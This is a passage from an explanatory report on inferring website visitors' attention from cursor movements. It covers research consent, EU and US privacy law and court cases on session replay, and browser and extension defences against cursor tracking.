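The wording of the request probably matters too. Nissenbaum cites research with Kirsten Martin in which people had a clearer sense of when sharing location data was appropriate if the data named a place, such as a hospital, instead of giving coordinates. Similarly, more people may agree to let a site record "mouse coordinates" than to let it estimate "which advertisements caught your eye", even if the site collects the same data in both cases. Widespread agreement to the first request would not show that people accept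 the second.

### How the researchers handled consent

Participants in the online advertising experiment were told about the recording, but not about the researchers' interest in advertisements until the questionnaire. Their one hint was an instruction to switch off any ad blocker. Leiva and colleagues report that participants had agreed to share their data and answers for later analysis, and that a team of legal experts approved the experiment.

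This omission seems fairly easy to defend. The study took less than a minute on average, and the questionnaire revealed the researchers' interest in advertisements before the study ended. Anyone who objected could still leave, though they would lose their 20 cents. The researchers also chose the products to search for, so the searches revealed little about the participants' lives.

The agreement to "later analysis" is more troubling because it is broad enough to cover inferences that participants could not have foreseen. The recordings are public, along with each person's age group and gender, so anyone can now try to draw such inferences.

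Latifzadeh and colleagues used an eye tracker in their 2025 laboratory study, so they did not need a surprise question and could be open about measuring gaze. They obtained written consent from their volunteers and approval from a university ethics panel. This openness could still affect the results, because people may read more carefully when they know an eye tracker is there, and telling them that the study is about advertisements could make them look at the advertisements.

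### Telling people without spoiling the measurement

Researchers can be open about recording and still get valid results, but it is harder to be open about exactly what they want to measure. One solution is to tell participants that they will answer a question about one part of the page, such as a result, a picture or an advertisement, and then choose the part at random. Participants would know the kind of inference being made without having a reason to look especially at the advertisement, though they might still pay more attention to the whole page. Researchers could explain everything afterwards and let people withdraw their recordings.

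Researchers could also measure how much full disclosure changes the results, rather than assume it ruins the measurement. Half of the participants would learn beforehand that the study was about the advertisement, and the other half would get only a general description. If disclosure raised the share who noticed the advertisement from 66% to 71%, researchers would need about 1,350 definite answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2020 experiment got 2,024 definite answers from 3,206 recruits, so this test would need about 4,300 recruits and cost only about $860 at 20 cents each.

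Many users of a live service come back, so the service could explain attention inference when they open an account, ask for consent, and start measuring a few weeks later. By then they may be browsing as usual again, even though they know about the inference.

### Volunteers and ordinary visitors

Smith, in *Privacy and trust attitudes in the intent to volunteer for data-tracking research*, describes users of online services as permitting companies to log and analyse highly personal information in return for valuable services. On this view, a website visitor has made much the same bargain as a paid volunteer.

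Unlike volunteers, who know that they are in a study and when it ends, a visitor to a commercial site may never learn that there was anything to agree to. The visitor may also be searching for help with a real illness or debt. The researchers hid their interest in advertisements from the volunteers for less than a minute, which does not justify a company hiding the same interest for as long as someone uses its site.

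Companies that want to measure their audience could also use volunteers. A site could invite a random sample of visitors, pay them, tell them about the recording and ask afterwards what they had noticed. If 66% of visitors notice an advertisement, a sample of 1,000 would estimate that share with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, without any hidden inference about other visitors. Visitors who accepted the invitation might differ from those who declined, but any measurement that depends on consent has this problem.

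A panel would be less useful for a search engine, which produces millions of different results pages, many of them seen by only a few people. To measure attention on those pages, its operator would have to ask ordinary users for consent and accept that some would refuse.

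## What European and American law require

European Union law generally requires a website to get a visitor's consent before its script sends their cursor movements to a server. The United States has no general federal rule of this kind. Americans who object to the recording mostly sue under state wiretapping laws, and since 2025 federal appeals courts have rejected several of these suits because the plaintiffs could not show that the recording had injured them.

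### When a European site has to ask

The cookie rule, Article 5(3) of the EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive, allows a company to store information on a person's device, or access information already stored there, only if the person has consented after a clear explanation. The company needs no consent if the sole purpose is to transmit a communication, or if the storage or access is strictly necessary for a service the person explicitly requested. An online shop can therefore remember what is in a visitor's basket without asking. Estimating whether the visitor noticed an advertisement fits neither exception, because visitors do not request it.

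The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explained in its *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023) how far the rule extends beyond cookies. On the board's reading, a company gains access when it instructs a device to send information back, for example through JavaScript. The information does not have to be personal data. It can be held in the device's working memory, however briefly, and it can come from a sensor or the user's typing.

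A script such as evtrack appears to meet every part of this test, although the guidelines do not mention cursor tracking. The browser holds each cursor position in memory, and the script tells it to send the positions to the site's server. Loading an image when the cursor enters an element, which works without JavaScript, would probably count too, because the board treats tracking pixels as both storage and access.

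Running the model inside the browser does not avoid the rule if the result leaves the device. On the board's reading, a site that sent only the word "noticed" would still need consent. This is slightly odd, since that word reveals much less about the visitor than the whole cursor trajectory.

Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) criticises the guidelines' very broad reading of "storage", "information" and "access", and notes that the board changed little in the final version of October 2024. The guidelines are not binding, but they influence regulators and courts, according to Mondaq's *Developments in Data Protection Law New EDPB Guidelines and Opinions*. A company could still argue, with some force, that a cursor position held for a few milliseconds is not "stored" in any ordinary sense, but the regulators who would investigate the company have already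 rejected that argument.

### When a cursor record is personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A cursor trajectory saved under a customer's account clearly qualifies. One saved under a cookie ID usually does too, because under the GDPR an online identifier can make a person identifiable.

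In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that even a changing IP address can be personal data if the site has a legal way to find out who was using it. The evtrack script sends an IP address with each trajectory, so a site that uses the script as supplied should assume that its recordings are personal data.

A trajectory with no address, cookie or account attached is a harder case. Under the GDPR, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use to identify them. In the tests described earlier, people were recognised by their movements only in groups of up to 28, so three seconds of movement recorded on a large site probably identifies nobody at present.

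The same record can also be personal data for one company and not for another. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice considered comments that an EU agency had passed to a consulting firm under code numbers. It held that coded data is not automatically personal data for a recipient who cannot connect it to anyone. A replay supplier that received only coded trajectories might therefore fall outside the GDPR, but a shop that could decode them would still be covered and would have to tell visitors that the supplier receives their data.

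Conclusions drawn from the recording are also personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an examiner's comments on a candidate's script, the Court of Justice held that personal data includes opinions and assessments about a person. On that reasoning, a stored inference that a customer noticed an advertisement is personal data even if it is wrong, and the customer can ask to see it and have it corrected.

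### Profiling and sensitive conclusions

The GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated processing that analyses or predicts a person's interests or behaviour, so it covers a model that estimates what somebody noticed. Profiling is legal, but the company must explain its purposes, and anyone can object to profiling for direct marketing at any time without giving a reason. Stricter rules apply to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan, but deciding which banner to show would rarely qualify.

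Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data revealing health, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. Companies can rarely use such data for advertising without explicit consent. The Court of Justice has interpreted "revealing" broadly. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data, even if the medicines needed no prescription and the customer might have been buying for somebody else.

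In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that the protection for sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. A site that used cursor movements to flag visitors for Parkinson's disease would therefore be processing health data even if, as in the Bing study, only about one flag in 130 was correct.

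It is less clear whether noticing an advertisement for a medicine reveals anything about health. Somebody who orders the medicine probably needs it or knows someone who does, but a cursor may slow beside an advertisement for many reasons. The case for extra protection is much stronger if the company infers that a visitor noticed the advertisement and uses that to put them in a group labelled "interested in diabetes treatment".

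### Which legal bases remain

Every use of personal data needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases, three of which a commercial site might plausibly use:

| Legal basis | Could it support attention inference? |
|---|---|
| Consent | Yes, if the request names the purpose and refusing is a real option |
| Necessity for a contract | Rarely, because a shop can sell a watch without knowing what the buyer looked at |
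| Legitimate interests | Sometimes, if the inference is necessary for a lawful aim and visitors' interests do not outweigh it |

Legitimate interests would be easiest to defend as a legal basis for a short-lived analysis of page layout, and hardest for advertising profiles. In the *Meta* case, the court held that users of a free social network could not reasonably expect it to use their data for personalised advertising without consent. This basis would cover only the analysis. The cookie rule applies to the recording and has no exception for legitimate interests, so the site would usually still need consent.

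Consent to one purpose does not cover another. If a site records visits to find faults in a page and also wants to estimate which advertisements people noticed, it has to describe both uses when it asks for consent.

A site remains responsible when it uses an outside supplier. In *Fashion ID* (2019), a clothing shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its pages, and the Court of Justice held it jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook. A shop that installs a replay script to serve both its own purposes and the supplier's would probably be in the same position.

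### Attention, emotion and the AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes data about a person's behavioural characteristics. Its definition of biometric data is wider than the GDPR's because the data does not have to identify anyone.

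Cursor movements could well be biometric data under this definition. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices treat the way someone types as biometric, and moving a mouse is very similar. An employer whose software inferred frustration from rapid, erratic cursor movements would therefore risk breaking the ban, even if the software worked poorly.

Noticing is different because it is neither an emotion nor an intention. The Commission's guidelines allow a university to use eye tracking to see where students are looking during an online exam, because the system infers no emotion. But they also list using an emotion recognition system to infer students' "interest and attention" as an example of a banned use. The two examples are consistent if "attention" in the second means a state of mind, such as being engaged or bored. On that reading, a school could estimate whether a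 pupil had seen an instruction on the screen, but not whether the pupil found the lesson boring. A product that turned cursor data into an "engagement score" would come close to the banned use.

The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and education does not cover online shops and search engines, because they do not deal with their visitors as employees or students. If these sites infer emotions, the Act's transparency rules still require them to tell visitors. Those rules would not require a site to disclose that it estimates which advertisements visitors notice, so visitors have to rely on the ePrivacy Directive and the GDPR for that disclosure.

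### The proposal to change the cookie rules

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing both laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package would move the consent rules for cookies into the GDPR and require websites to obey a signal from the visitor's browser, so that people could refuse once for all sites. On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed their position in the Council of the EU. According to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), they removed both proposed articles.

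The Council's text lists six purposes that would need no consent. They include counting an audience and measuring contextual advertisements, which are matched to the page rather than the visitor. Every other purpose would still need consent, and a site would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again.

The exemption for contextual advertisements could matter a great deal for attention inference. A search engine might argue that estimating whether people noticed a watch advertisement next to results for "rolex watches" is just measuring the advertisement's performance. Regulators could reply that measuring means counting views and clicks, and that a model that judges each visitor goes further. An exemption limited to totals would fit the evidence better, since the models are much more reliable for a whole audience than for one person.

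KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Council also wants to state explicitly that companies may rely on legitimate interests when they use personal data to develop or run AI. That would make it easier to train an attention model on existing recordings, but companies would still need consent to make new ones unless their purpose was on the exempt list. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for coded data.

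None of this is law. The European Parliament has received more than 1,000 amendments, and KIberblick expects it to settle its position in February 2027, after which it must negotiate with the Council. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, sums up the Council's aim as fewer cookie banners, but not too few. Max Schrems of the privacy group noyb blames lobbying by a tracking industry that fears consumers being able to say no. California has taken the opposite approach to browser signals. A law signed in October 2025 requires browsers to offer one from January 2027.

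### American wiretap laws

Visitors who sue over cursor recording usually rely on laws written against telephone tapping. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows an interception if one party to the communication agrees, and the website is a party. Pennsylvania and California generally require everyone's consent, so their laws are more useful to visitors. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), which dates from 1967, also allows damages of $5,000 per violation without proof of financial loss. A class of 100,000 visitors could in theory claim $500 million, which helps explain why law firms bring so many of these cases.

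Websites often reply that the replay supplier is merely their tool. In 2021, a federal judge in California accepted this argument in a suit against the diet company Noom and its supplier FullStory. She found that FullStory was "not a third-party eavesdropper", according to Bloomberg Law's *Noom and Its Vendor Dodge ‘Eavesdropping’ Claim From Consumers* (2021). A supplier that uses the recordings for its own products would find it harder to make that argument.

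Another defence is that wiretap laws protect the contents of a communication, and moving a cursor across a page communicates nothing. This is fairly persuasive for raw coordinates, which the visitor did not mean to send to anyone, but less so for clicks and search terms. In the main rulings of 2025, the federal appeals courts dismissed the cases at an earlier stage, so they did not have to decide how this defence applies to cursors.

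### The need for an injury

Anyone who sues in an American federal court needs standing, which means they must have suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Showing that the defendant broke a law is not enough by itself. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court told judges to ask whether the injury resembles a harm that courts have traditionally recognised.

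In *TransUnion*, a credit agency had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and serious criminals. The court let people sue if the agency had sent their misleading reports to other businesses, but not if the mark had stayed in its files. For the same reason, a website that wrongly concluded that a visitor had noticed an advertisement, and told nobody, would probably be safe from a federal suit.

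The Court of Justice took a different approach in a similar case, *Österreichische Post* (2023). Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to guess people's political sympathies, and one man was upset to learn that it had linked him to a particular party, although the postal service had not shared the guess. The court held that he had to show damage to win compensation, but that the damage did not have to meet any minimum level of seriousness. European regulators can also fine a company without proof of damage.

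### Popa v. Microsoft

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, issued the leading American ruling on session replay on 26 August 2025. The plaintiff, Ashley Popa, had visited the website of Pet Supplies Plus, which used Microsoft's replay software, Clarity. According to her complaint, Clarity sorted what it captured into more than 30 categories, including mouse movements, scrolling, typed text, and the visitor's device and country. She had hovered over some products and clicked on them. The software also captured part of her address but masked the street number and zip code.

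Popa sued under Pennsylvania's wiretap law and for intrusion upon seclusion, the traditional claim against prying into someone's private affairs. Rakoff (2025), in *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation*, compared her complaint with that claim and with the claim for publicising private facts. Both claims require something that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The standard legal examples are a neighbour photographing someone's bedroom through a telescope and a publisher printing a picture of a woman nursing her child. At most, Popa's complaint showed that Clarity had collected her pet-shop preferences and the name of her street.

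Rakoff thought the recording was most like a store clerk watching shoppers to see which aisles were popular or what was hindering sales. Popa replied that Pennsylvania had made the interception illegal, which should be enough. Rakoff rejected the argument because a legislature cannot turn something harmless into an injury just by banning it. The court therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether Microsoft had broken the wiretap law.

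The comparison with a clerk fits Popa's complaint reasonably well, since she did not accuse anyone of using her cursor movements to infer her attention, age or health. The comparison is less apt when a model makes such inferences. Rakoff also left room for suits over sensitive medical or financial information. If a company concluded from a visitor's cursor movements that they had Parkinson's disease, the visitor would have a much stronger case than Popa.

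In *Ninth Circuit takes cautious approach to privacy and data security standing*, Dempsey considers the ruling part of an approach slightly more restrictive than that of some other circuits.

### GameStop and the cases that followed

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, had dismissed a nearly identical case earlier that month. Amber Cook had visited the website of GameStop, a video game retailer that also used Clarity. She moved her mouse, typed in the search bar and put a product in her basket, but did not enter her name, address or payment details. Fisher (2025), in *Amber Cook v. GameStop Inc*, found that Clarity had captured nothing sensitive and that GameStop had shared the recording only with its supplier, not the public.

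Cook pointed to two earlier cases in which the same court had let people sue over online tracking. Fisher said those cases were different because the companies had broken their own promises. The children's channel Nickelodeon had told parents that it collected no personal information about their children, and Google had bypassed browsers' privacy settings. GameStop had promised nothing and had disclosed the recording in a policy, though Cook said the policy was buried at the bottom of the site. Companies therefore have an awkward incentive to promise nothing, since a company that infers attention is easier to sue if it has promised not to.

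In May 2026, the Third Circuit let only two of eight plaintiffs go ahead with their claims against the outdoor shops Bass Pro and Cabela's (Freeman 2026, *In re BPS Direct*). Those two had bought something, and the replay scripts had captured their full card numbers. The other six had only browsed, which the court held was no more private than walking around a shop. The card numbers decided the outcome, since the cursor data was much the same for all eight.

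The plaintiffs had also argued that replay suppliers could link visits to different sites and identify a visitor. Freeman dismissed this as a theoretical path to injury, because the plaintiffs did not allege that the suppliers had done it on these sites. The same reasoning would seriously hinder anyone suing over attention inference, because they would have to allege that the site had actually run a model on their movements. A visitor usually has no way to find that out.

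Other courts have followed the appeals courts' approach:

- **Noom:** A federal judge dismissed another proposed class action against the company over session replay in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *Noom Defeats Privacy Suit Over Session Replay* (2026). A court in Maryland had dismissed an earlier one in 2023 for lack of standing.
- **Crypto.com:** Visitors said the site had let other companies track them after they rejected cookies. The judge found the data was not sensitive enough to injure them, as Law360's *Crypto.com Beats Website Users' Tracking Suit, For Now* reports. In the EU, ignoring a refusal would be a clear breach of the cookie rule.
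- **Magnite:** In July 2026, a California court refused to let two people sue this advertising company on behalf of a large class, because it would have to examine separately what Magnite had collected about each member.

Mayer Brown reported the Magnite decision in August in *California District Court Relies on Popa v. Microsoft to Deny Class Certification* (2026), describing it as a significant development for hundreds of pending CIPA cases. The law firm writes for the companies that defend such cases, so it has reason to stress the ruling's importance. But the ruling could matter a lot, because few people will pay for their own lawsuit over $5,000.

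When a federal court finds that a plaintiff lacks standing, it does not decide whether the recording was legal. Popa had brought another suit, against the retailer Harriet Carter Gifts, over the tracking of her online shopping for pet stairs. *Web Tracking Wiretap Case Remanded To State Court For Lack Of Standing* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in 2026 the Third Circuit found that she lacked standing in that suit too, but sent the wiretap claim back to a Pennsylvania state court. State courts do not have to follow the federal rule on standing, so a company can have a claim dismissed for lack of standing in federal court and still face it in state court.

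### When the data is sensitive

Suits over health information have done much better. A California judge let a wiretap claim proceed against a laser hair removal chain that allegedly shared customers' health information with Google (Law360, *Laser Hair Removal Co. Can't Shave Google Tracking Suit*). Another judge certified four classes of Facebook users who accuse Meta of collecting health information through tracking tools on healthcare providers' websites (Law360, *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*). A third judge approved a $59.5 million settlement over a menstrual tracking app that shared data with Google (Law360, *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*).

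Courts also take privacy claims seriously when they don't involve health. Freeman cites a 2025 ruling from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., that a person could sue after a news site secretly told Meta which videos they had watched, because people's choice of media can reveal private interests. In July 2026, a judge dismissed only part of a suit over tracking on an adult website, Mealey's reports in *Judge Partly Dismisses Data-Tracking Class Suit Against Adult Website* (2026).

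These cases involved tracking people's health, viewing or browsing, and none depended on estimating attention from a cursor. They still suggest that such an estimate would be legally riskiest when it reveals similar information. A record of which headlines held somebody's attention on a news site, for example, is closer to a viewing history than to a preference for pet food. A court might accept that comparison, but it would also have to accept an estimate in place of a record of what the person actually watched.

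### California's rules on inferences

California regulates cursor data more directly through the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which applies to larger businesses, including those with annual revenue above about $26.6 million. The CCPA defines personal information to include a person's interaction with a website or advertisement, as well as inferences that a business draws from such data to profile someone's preferences, characteristics or behaviour.

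In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general concluded that people who ask to see their data are generally entitled to see these inferences too, even if the business produced them itself. The business can withhold its model as a trade secret, but usually not the inferences. A customer could therefore learn that a shop had labelled them "ignores discount offers", but not how the shop arrived at that label. If a business adds a single inference to a total and does not keep it, the inference probably does not create a profile.

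The CCPA mostly lets people refuse afterwards, whereas European law requires the company to ask first. Californians can have their data deleted or corrected, and can tell a business to stop selling it or sharing it for targeted advertising. They generally cannot stop the business from recording their cursor for its own use. Under the Act, they can sue only over certain data breaches, and enforcement is otherwise left to the state.

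### A shop and its discount banner

An invented online shop sells kitchenware to people in France and California. It shows a banner offering 10% off, records where each visitor's cursor goes and uses a model to estimate who noticed the offer. The GDPR applies to its French visitors even if the shop is based in America, because it sells to them and monitors their behaviour. Its legal position depends on what it does with the verdicts:

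| What the shop does | French visitors | Californian visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Counts how many people noticed, then deletes the recordings | Must consent to the recording | Must get a notice if the CCPA applies, but would probably fail in a federal suit |
| Saves "missed the banner" in a customer's account and shows the offer again | Must consent to the recording, and can object to the marketing profile | Can ask to see, correct or delete a verdict that forms part of a profile |
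| Sends the verdict to an advertising network | Must also know who receives it before they consent | Can opt out of the sharing |
| Does the same with products for managing an illness | Would probably have to give explicit consent | Would have a better chance of showing an injury in court |

The first row would change if the Council's exemption for audience measurement became law and covered cursor recordings. The shop could then count how many people noticed its discount banner without asking for their consent, as long as it used the recordings only for audience measurement. The exemption for contextual advertisements might not help, because a shop's banner for its own discount may not count as a contextual advertisement.

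Suppose the shop has 100,000 visitors and its model makes errors at the same rates as in the earlier example. It would label 41,900 people as having missed the banner, although 19,800 of them had noticed it. In France, any of those 19,800 with an account could ask what the shop had concluded about them and have it corrected. In California, they could do the same if the label formed part of a profile and the CCPA applied. A federal court would probably dismiss a suit over the mistake, because it would not recognise being shown a saucepan offer twice as an injury.

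## Ways to block, distort or limit cursor tracking

Visitors usually cannot tell whether a site runs an attention model on their cursor movements, but they can try to keep the site from getting usable data. Browser makers could also limit the cursor data that scripts receive, and site owners could collect less. Most of these defences are better at stopping a site from recognising a visitor than from estimating what the visitor noticed, because a short, rough cursor trajectory is enough for that estimate.

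### Adding false movements

Leiva and colleagues released a Chrome extension, MouseFaker, with their 2021 paper on predicting age and gender. Each time the browser reports a real movement, the extension also sends the page a false mousemove event with a random nearby position and a slightly different time. The visitor sees no change because the extension does not move the cursor.

In the invented visit from earlier, the script recorded Mira's cursor at (400, 200) and then at (480, 260). With the extension running, the log might contain (400, 200), (400.2, 199.9), (480, 260), (480.1, 260.2). The cursor now seems to almost stop after every movement.

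Leiva and colleagues first gave the distorted trajectories to the network they had already trained. Shifts of up to 0.25 pixels were enough to reduce it to guessing. They then trained the network again, this time on trajectories distorted by up to one pixel:

| Training data | Test data | Age group (AUC) | Gender (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.712 | 0.650 |
| Original | Distorted | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
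| Distorted | Distorted | 0.607 | 0.631 |

The last row is strong evidence against the paper's description of the noise as "a robust countermeasure". The retrained network kept about half of its advantage over guessing (0.5) for age and 87% of it for gender. The test set was small, so the drop for gender could easily be due to chance.

The first network probably failed because it had learned from positions about 150 milliseconds apart, while the extension doubled the number of positions and put a near-standstill after each real one. But every real position was still in the log, so a network trained on such data could learn to work around the false ones. A tracking company could make its own training data by adding the same noise to old recordings.

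Leiva and colleagues tested the noise only against inference of age and gender. It would probably hide attention even less well, because a shift of under a pixel cannot hide that Mira's cursor stopped 100 pixels from the advertisement. The image networks from 2020 would receive almost the same picture, so they might not need retraining.

Noise large enough to hide her approach would have to move the cursor by hundreds of pixels, and replace the real positions instead of joining them. Random shifts also tend to cancel out. If each position is off by about 100 pixels and the script stores 25 of them in one small area, their average is off by only about

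$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{25}} = 20 \text{ pixels}$$

### Discarding the false events

A site can avoid retraining by discarding the false events, and browsers make this easy. Buchanan (2015), in *Intent to Implement and Ship*, announced the isTrusted property for Chrome, which is true if a user's action generated the event and false if a script created or modified it. Its main purpose was to help extensions such as Password Alert distinguish the user's actions from those of a page's script. According to MDN, a reference site for web developers, the property is read-only and has been available across browsers since July 2015.

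A tracking script can recover the original trajectory by ignoring every event marked false. Leiva and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They wrote in 2021 that none of the major mouse-tracking companies filtered out such events, but they expected the companies to start doing so. Even without the mark, the false events would be identifiable in a log because each one is within a pixel of the position before it.

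MouseFaker is a research prototype that people have to install through Chrome's developer mode. They can switch it off for particular sites, such as a bank that checks mouse movements for fraud.

Anwar's *MouseVader*, a Firefox extension, instead sends random movements in the background while a page is open. A script generates these too, so the same filter removes them. The extension had 39 users and had not been updated since July 2022. It also requires access to the user's data on all websites, which is a lot of trust to place in a little-used tool. Because so few people use it, a site that detected its false events could narrow a visitor down to a very small group.

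### Disguising the mouse before the browser sees it

Leiva and colleagues planned a program that would run in the operating system, because browsers treat cursor movements that come from it as genuine. Developers of Whonix, an operating system that sends its traffic through the Tor anonymity network, have been building a similar program called Kloak, which originally disguised typing by delaying each key press by a random time.

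Random delays worked badly for mice, according to *Better mouse obfuscation*. One developer's mouse produced about 370 events a second, so events piled up until nearly all of them waited the maximum time, which removed most of the randomness. The delays also left the shape of the path unchanged. The developers then merged movements so that the pointer jumped from place to place, but they found the resulting lag unacceptable.

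Their next version has two cursors. One follows the hand immediately and is visible only to the user. The browser receives the position of the other, which follows the first with random delays, and a click takes effect when this second cursor reaches the place where the user clicked. The program works only with certain Linux display software. If an early version locked up, the user could lose all keyboard and mouse control and have to force the computer off.

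Delaying the cursor in this way should make it harder to recognise people by the fine detail of their movements, and a site cannot use isTrusted to filter out the delayed movements. It would do much less to hide what people are paying attention to. If Mira rests her cursor beside an advertisement for a second, the delayed cursor will probably end up there too.

### Less precise clocks

Firefox can report times to scripts less precisely and add random variation to them. Thorin lists the settings for both in *Javascript setTimeout can be used for high resolution clock*. They are part of Firefox's wider protection against fingerprinting, or recognising a browser by its combination of features. Tor Browser, which is based on Firefox, also uses this protection. The altered times may make animations, games and other programs that need exact timing run less smoothly.

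Coarser timestamps hide the rhythm of fast movements but not a long pause. If a browser rounded times to the nearest 100 milliseconds, Mira's pause of 1,350 milliseconds would appear as 1,300 or 1,400. Attention models also do not depend much on time, since AdSight's error rose only slightly when its designers removed the time spent at each position.

In *Mouse Tracking Defenses in Tor Browser*, a contributor using the name cypherpunks similarly argued that position, speed, direction and longer-term timing would still be available for recognising people, as would habits such as where someone tends to click after opening a link.

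Joel (2020) asked in *Adding defenses against keystroke and mouse stylometry into TBB* whether Tor Browser had any defence against recording mouse movements, and the developer Tom Ritter answered that it did not. Ritter thought such attacks had a high false positive rate, and gave them a lower priority than fingerprinting methods already in use. Later studies have recognised individuals within small groups, which strengthens the case for a defence, but Ritter's doubt still seems reasonable for a network with very many users.

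### Blocking the script

A script blocker compares the address of each script with a list of known trackers and blocks any that match. When this works, the tracking company receives no cursor trajectory, so it has no data to clean up or use for retraining. An ad blocker can also remove the advertisement itself, so the visitor has no ad to notice. Leiva and colleagues point out that blocking also reduces websites' income.

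Blocklists work best against well-known suppliers of tracking scripts. A site can get around a blocklist by running its own copy of a library such as evtrack, or by serving a supplier's script from its own address. Turning off JavaScript stops both methods, but it also breaks many pages, and a site could still use its style sheet to detect when the cursor reaches an advertisement.

AdExchanger reported that Google considered adding a script blocker to Chrome's Incognito mode to stop companies from using fingerprinting to get around the mode's protections. In October 2025, Google listed the feature under "Do not launch".

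### Asking permission to follow the cursor

Leiva and colleagues suggest that a browser could list the sensitive features a page uses, or ask the visitor before allowing them. This would protect people who have never heard of cursor tracking, which an extension cannot do. But many pages respond to the mouse for ordinary reasons, so people would be asked constantly.

A browser could ask for permission less often if it withheld only the cursor's exact position. The same contributor to the Tor discussion argued that most pages mostly need to know when someone clicks or when the cursor enters an element, so browsers could make exact positions opt-in at higher security settings. Ritter mentioned a simpler rule, never reporting the position, which should be tolerable on many sites because phone users already manage without hovering. Either rule would break games and drawing programs and cause some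 pop-up labels to malfunction.

Websites could get around a rule that hid only coordinates. A page could divide a window of 1,280 by 1,000 pixels into 800 invisible squares, each 40 pixels wide, and record when the cursor entered each one. That would be enough to show Mira approaching the advertisement and turning back. The browser would have to stop reporting hovers too to prevent this, which would break drop-down menus that open when the cursor passes over them.

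### Time limits and the privacy budget

Leiva and colleagues also suggest that browsers block further mousemove events once a script has received them for more than a set number of seconds in a row. A script could evade a simple version of this limit by pausing briefly and then resuming, so the browser would have to count the total listening time for the whole page.

Even a strict time limit on tracking would do little to hide attention. On the 2025 laboratory recordings, a model given the first five seconds of a visit did nearly as well as one given ten. A limit of two or three seconds might reduce the model's accuracy, but it would interrupt anyone dragging a file or drawing a line. Time limits would be more useful for preventing sites from identifying people by their cursor movements, since the networks that did this in the ten-person study needed 600 cursor positions at a time.

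Leiva and colleagues based this idea on the Privacy Budget, a Google proposal from 2019 to limit how much identifying information each site could collect. One way to measure such information is in bits. A fact that is true of a fraction $f$ of users reveals

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{f} \text{ bits}$$

so a screen size shared by one person in eight reveals three bits. Ten bits of unrelated facts would narrow a visitor down to a group of about one in 1,024. Once a site had used up its budget, the browser would refuse further requests or give vague answers. Video calls and 3D games would probably have needed an exemption, which the visitor could grant through a permission prompt.

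Chromium, which develops Chrome's underlying code, called the budget its "overarching strategy" against fingerprinting. But Pete Snyder, a privacy researcher at the rival browser company Brave, told Digiday that the budget was "kind of poisoning the space". Google never put the budget into effect. The page for *Combating Fingerprinting with a Privacy Budget*, archived in January 2024, marks the proposal as no longer active.

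The budget would have been a poor fit for attention inference anyway, because it was meant for fairly stable facts that distinguish one person or device from another, such as which graphics card a device has. Whether Mira noticed a watch advertisement changes from page to page and hardly helps anyone identify her, although she may want to keep it private. Leiva and colleagues imagined a separate budget for mouse data that users could adjust, but a browser would need to measure how much a trajectory reveals about attention, and nobody has proposed how to do that.

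### Keeping only part of the trajectory

Site owners can reduce the risk by storing less, and European law already requires them to keep no more personal data than they need. Brückner, Arapakis and Leiva (2021), in *When Choice Happens*, tested how much of a trajectory a model needs. They cut recordings to the first, middle or last 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200 positions, then trained recurrent networks on what was left:

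| What the network predicted | Recordings | Average length | What worked well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether people said they had noticed an advertisement | 716 | 20 positions | The first 20 positions |
| Whether people who left without clicking were satisfied | 133 | 25 positions | The last 10 positions |
| Whether people were frustrated | 259 | 93 positions | Usually the middle 10 or 20 positions |

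For advertisements, the first 20 positions, or about three seconds of movement, worked as well as the first 100. This result is weak because the median recording had only 15 positions, so keeping the first 20 meant keeping everything for more than half of the visits. The frustration result is also weak, since only 30 of the 259 recordings came from frustrated people.

A site loses almost nothing by making shorter recordings, and it saves storage and training time. Brückner and colleagues argue that shorter recordings would also make it very difficult to profile a visitor, but add that this "remains to be validated". That seems doubtful for age and gender, because the 2021 profiling model used an average of 25 positions, and a limit of 20 would leave it most of its usual data. Recognising a person should become much harder, because a site would need 30 such visits to collect 600 positions.

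In the University of Luxembourg's *Mouse movements reveal your behaviour* (2021), Arapakis presents partial recording, in which a site keeps only the beginning of the cursor data, as a response to the privacy problems of mouse tracking. This does not protect people from attention inference, because the beginning is the part that predicts whether they noticed an advertisement. To also detect frustration and satisfaction, a site would need the middle and the end, so it would record nearly everything.

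### Processing on the visitor's device

A site could run its attention model in the visitor's browser and send back only the result, so it would have no cursor trajectory to reanalyse later. These models are small enough for this to be practical, and a data breach would expose much less. However, the site could not replay visits or use old recordings to improve its model.

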